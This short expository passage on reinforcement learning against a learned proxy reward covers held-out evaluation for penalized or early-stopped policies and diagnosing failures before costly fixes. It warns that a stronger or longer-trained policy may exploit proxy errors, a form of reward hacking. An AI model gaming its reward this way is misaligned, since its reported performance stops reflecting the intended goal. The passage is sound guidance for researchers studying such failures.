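If a trusted test shows that a penalized or early-stopped policy is good enough, and nobody plans to change the proxy or train further, an engineer who only wants a working system doesn't need to know why the earlier policy failed. The final test should exclude any prompts used to choose the penalty or the stopping point, because the best score among many attempts is partly luck.

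Finding the cause matters more when the possible fixes are expensive. Collecting 50,000 new comparisons would be a waste if the problem was an unstable optimizer, and training on the true reward for a small set of checkable problems could reveal that instability first. It is also worth finding the cause before weakening the penalty, training for longer or using the same proxy with a stronger policy, since each of these could expose errors in the proxy that the current policy never reaches.
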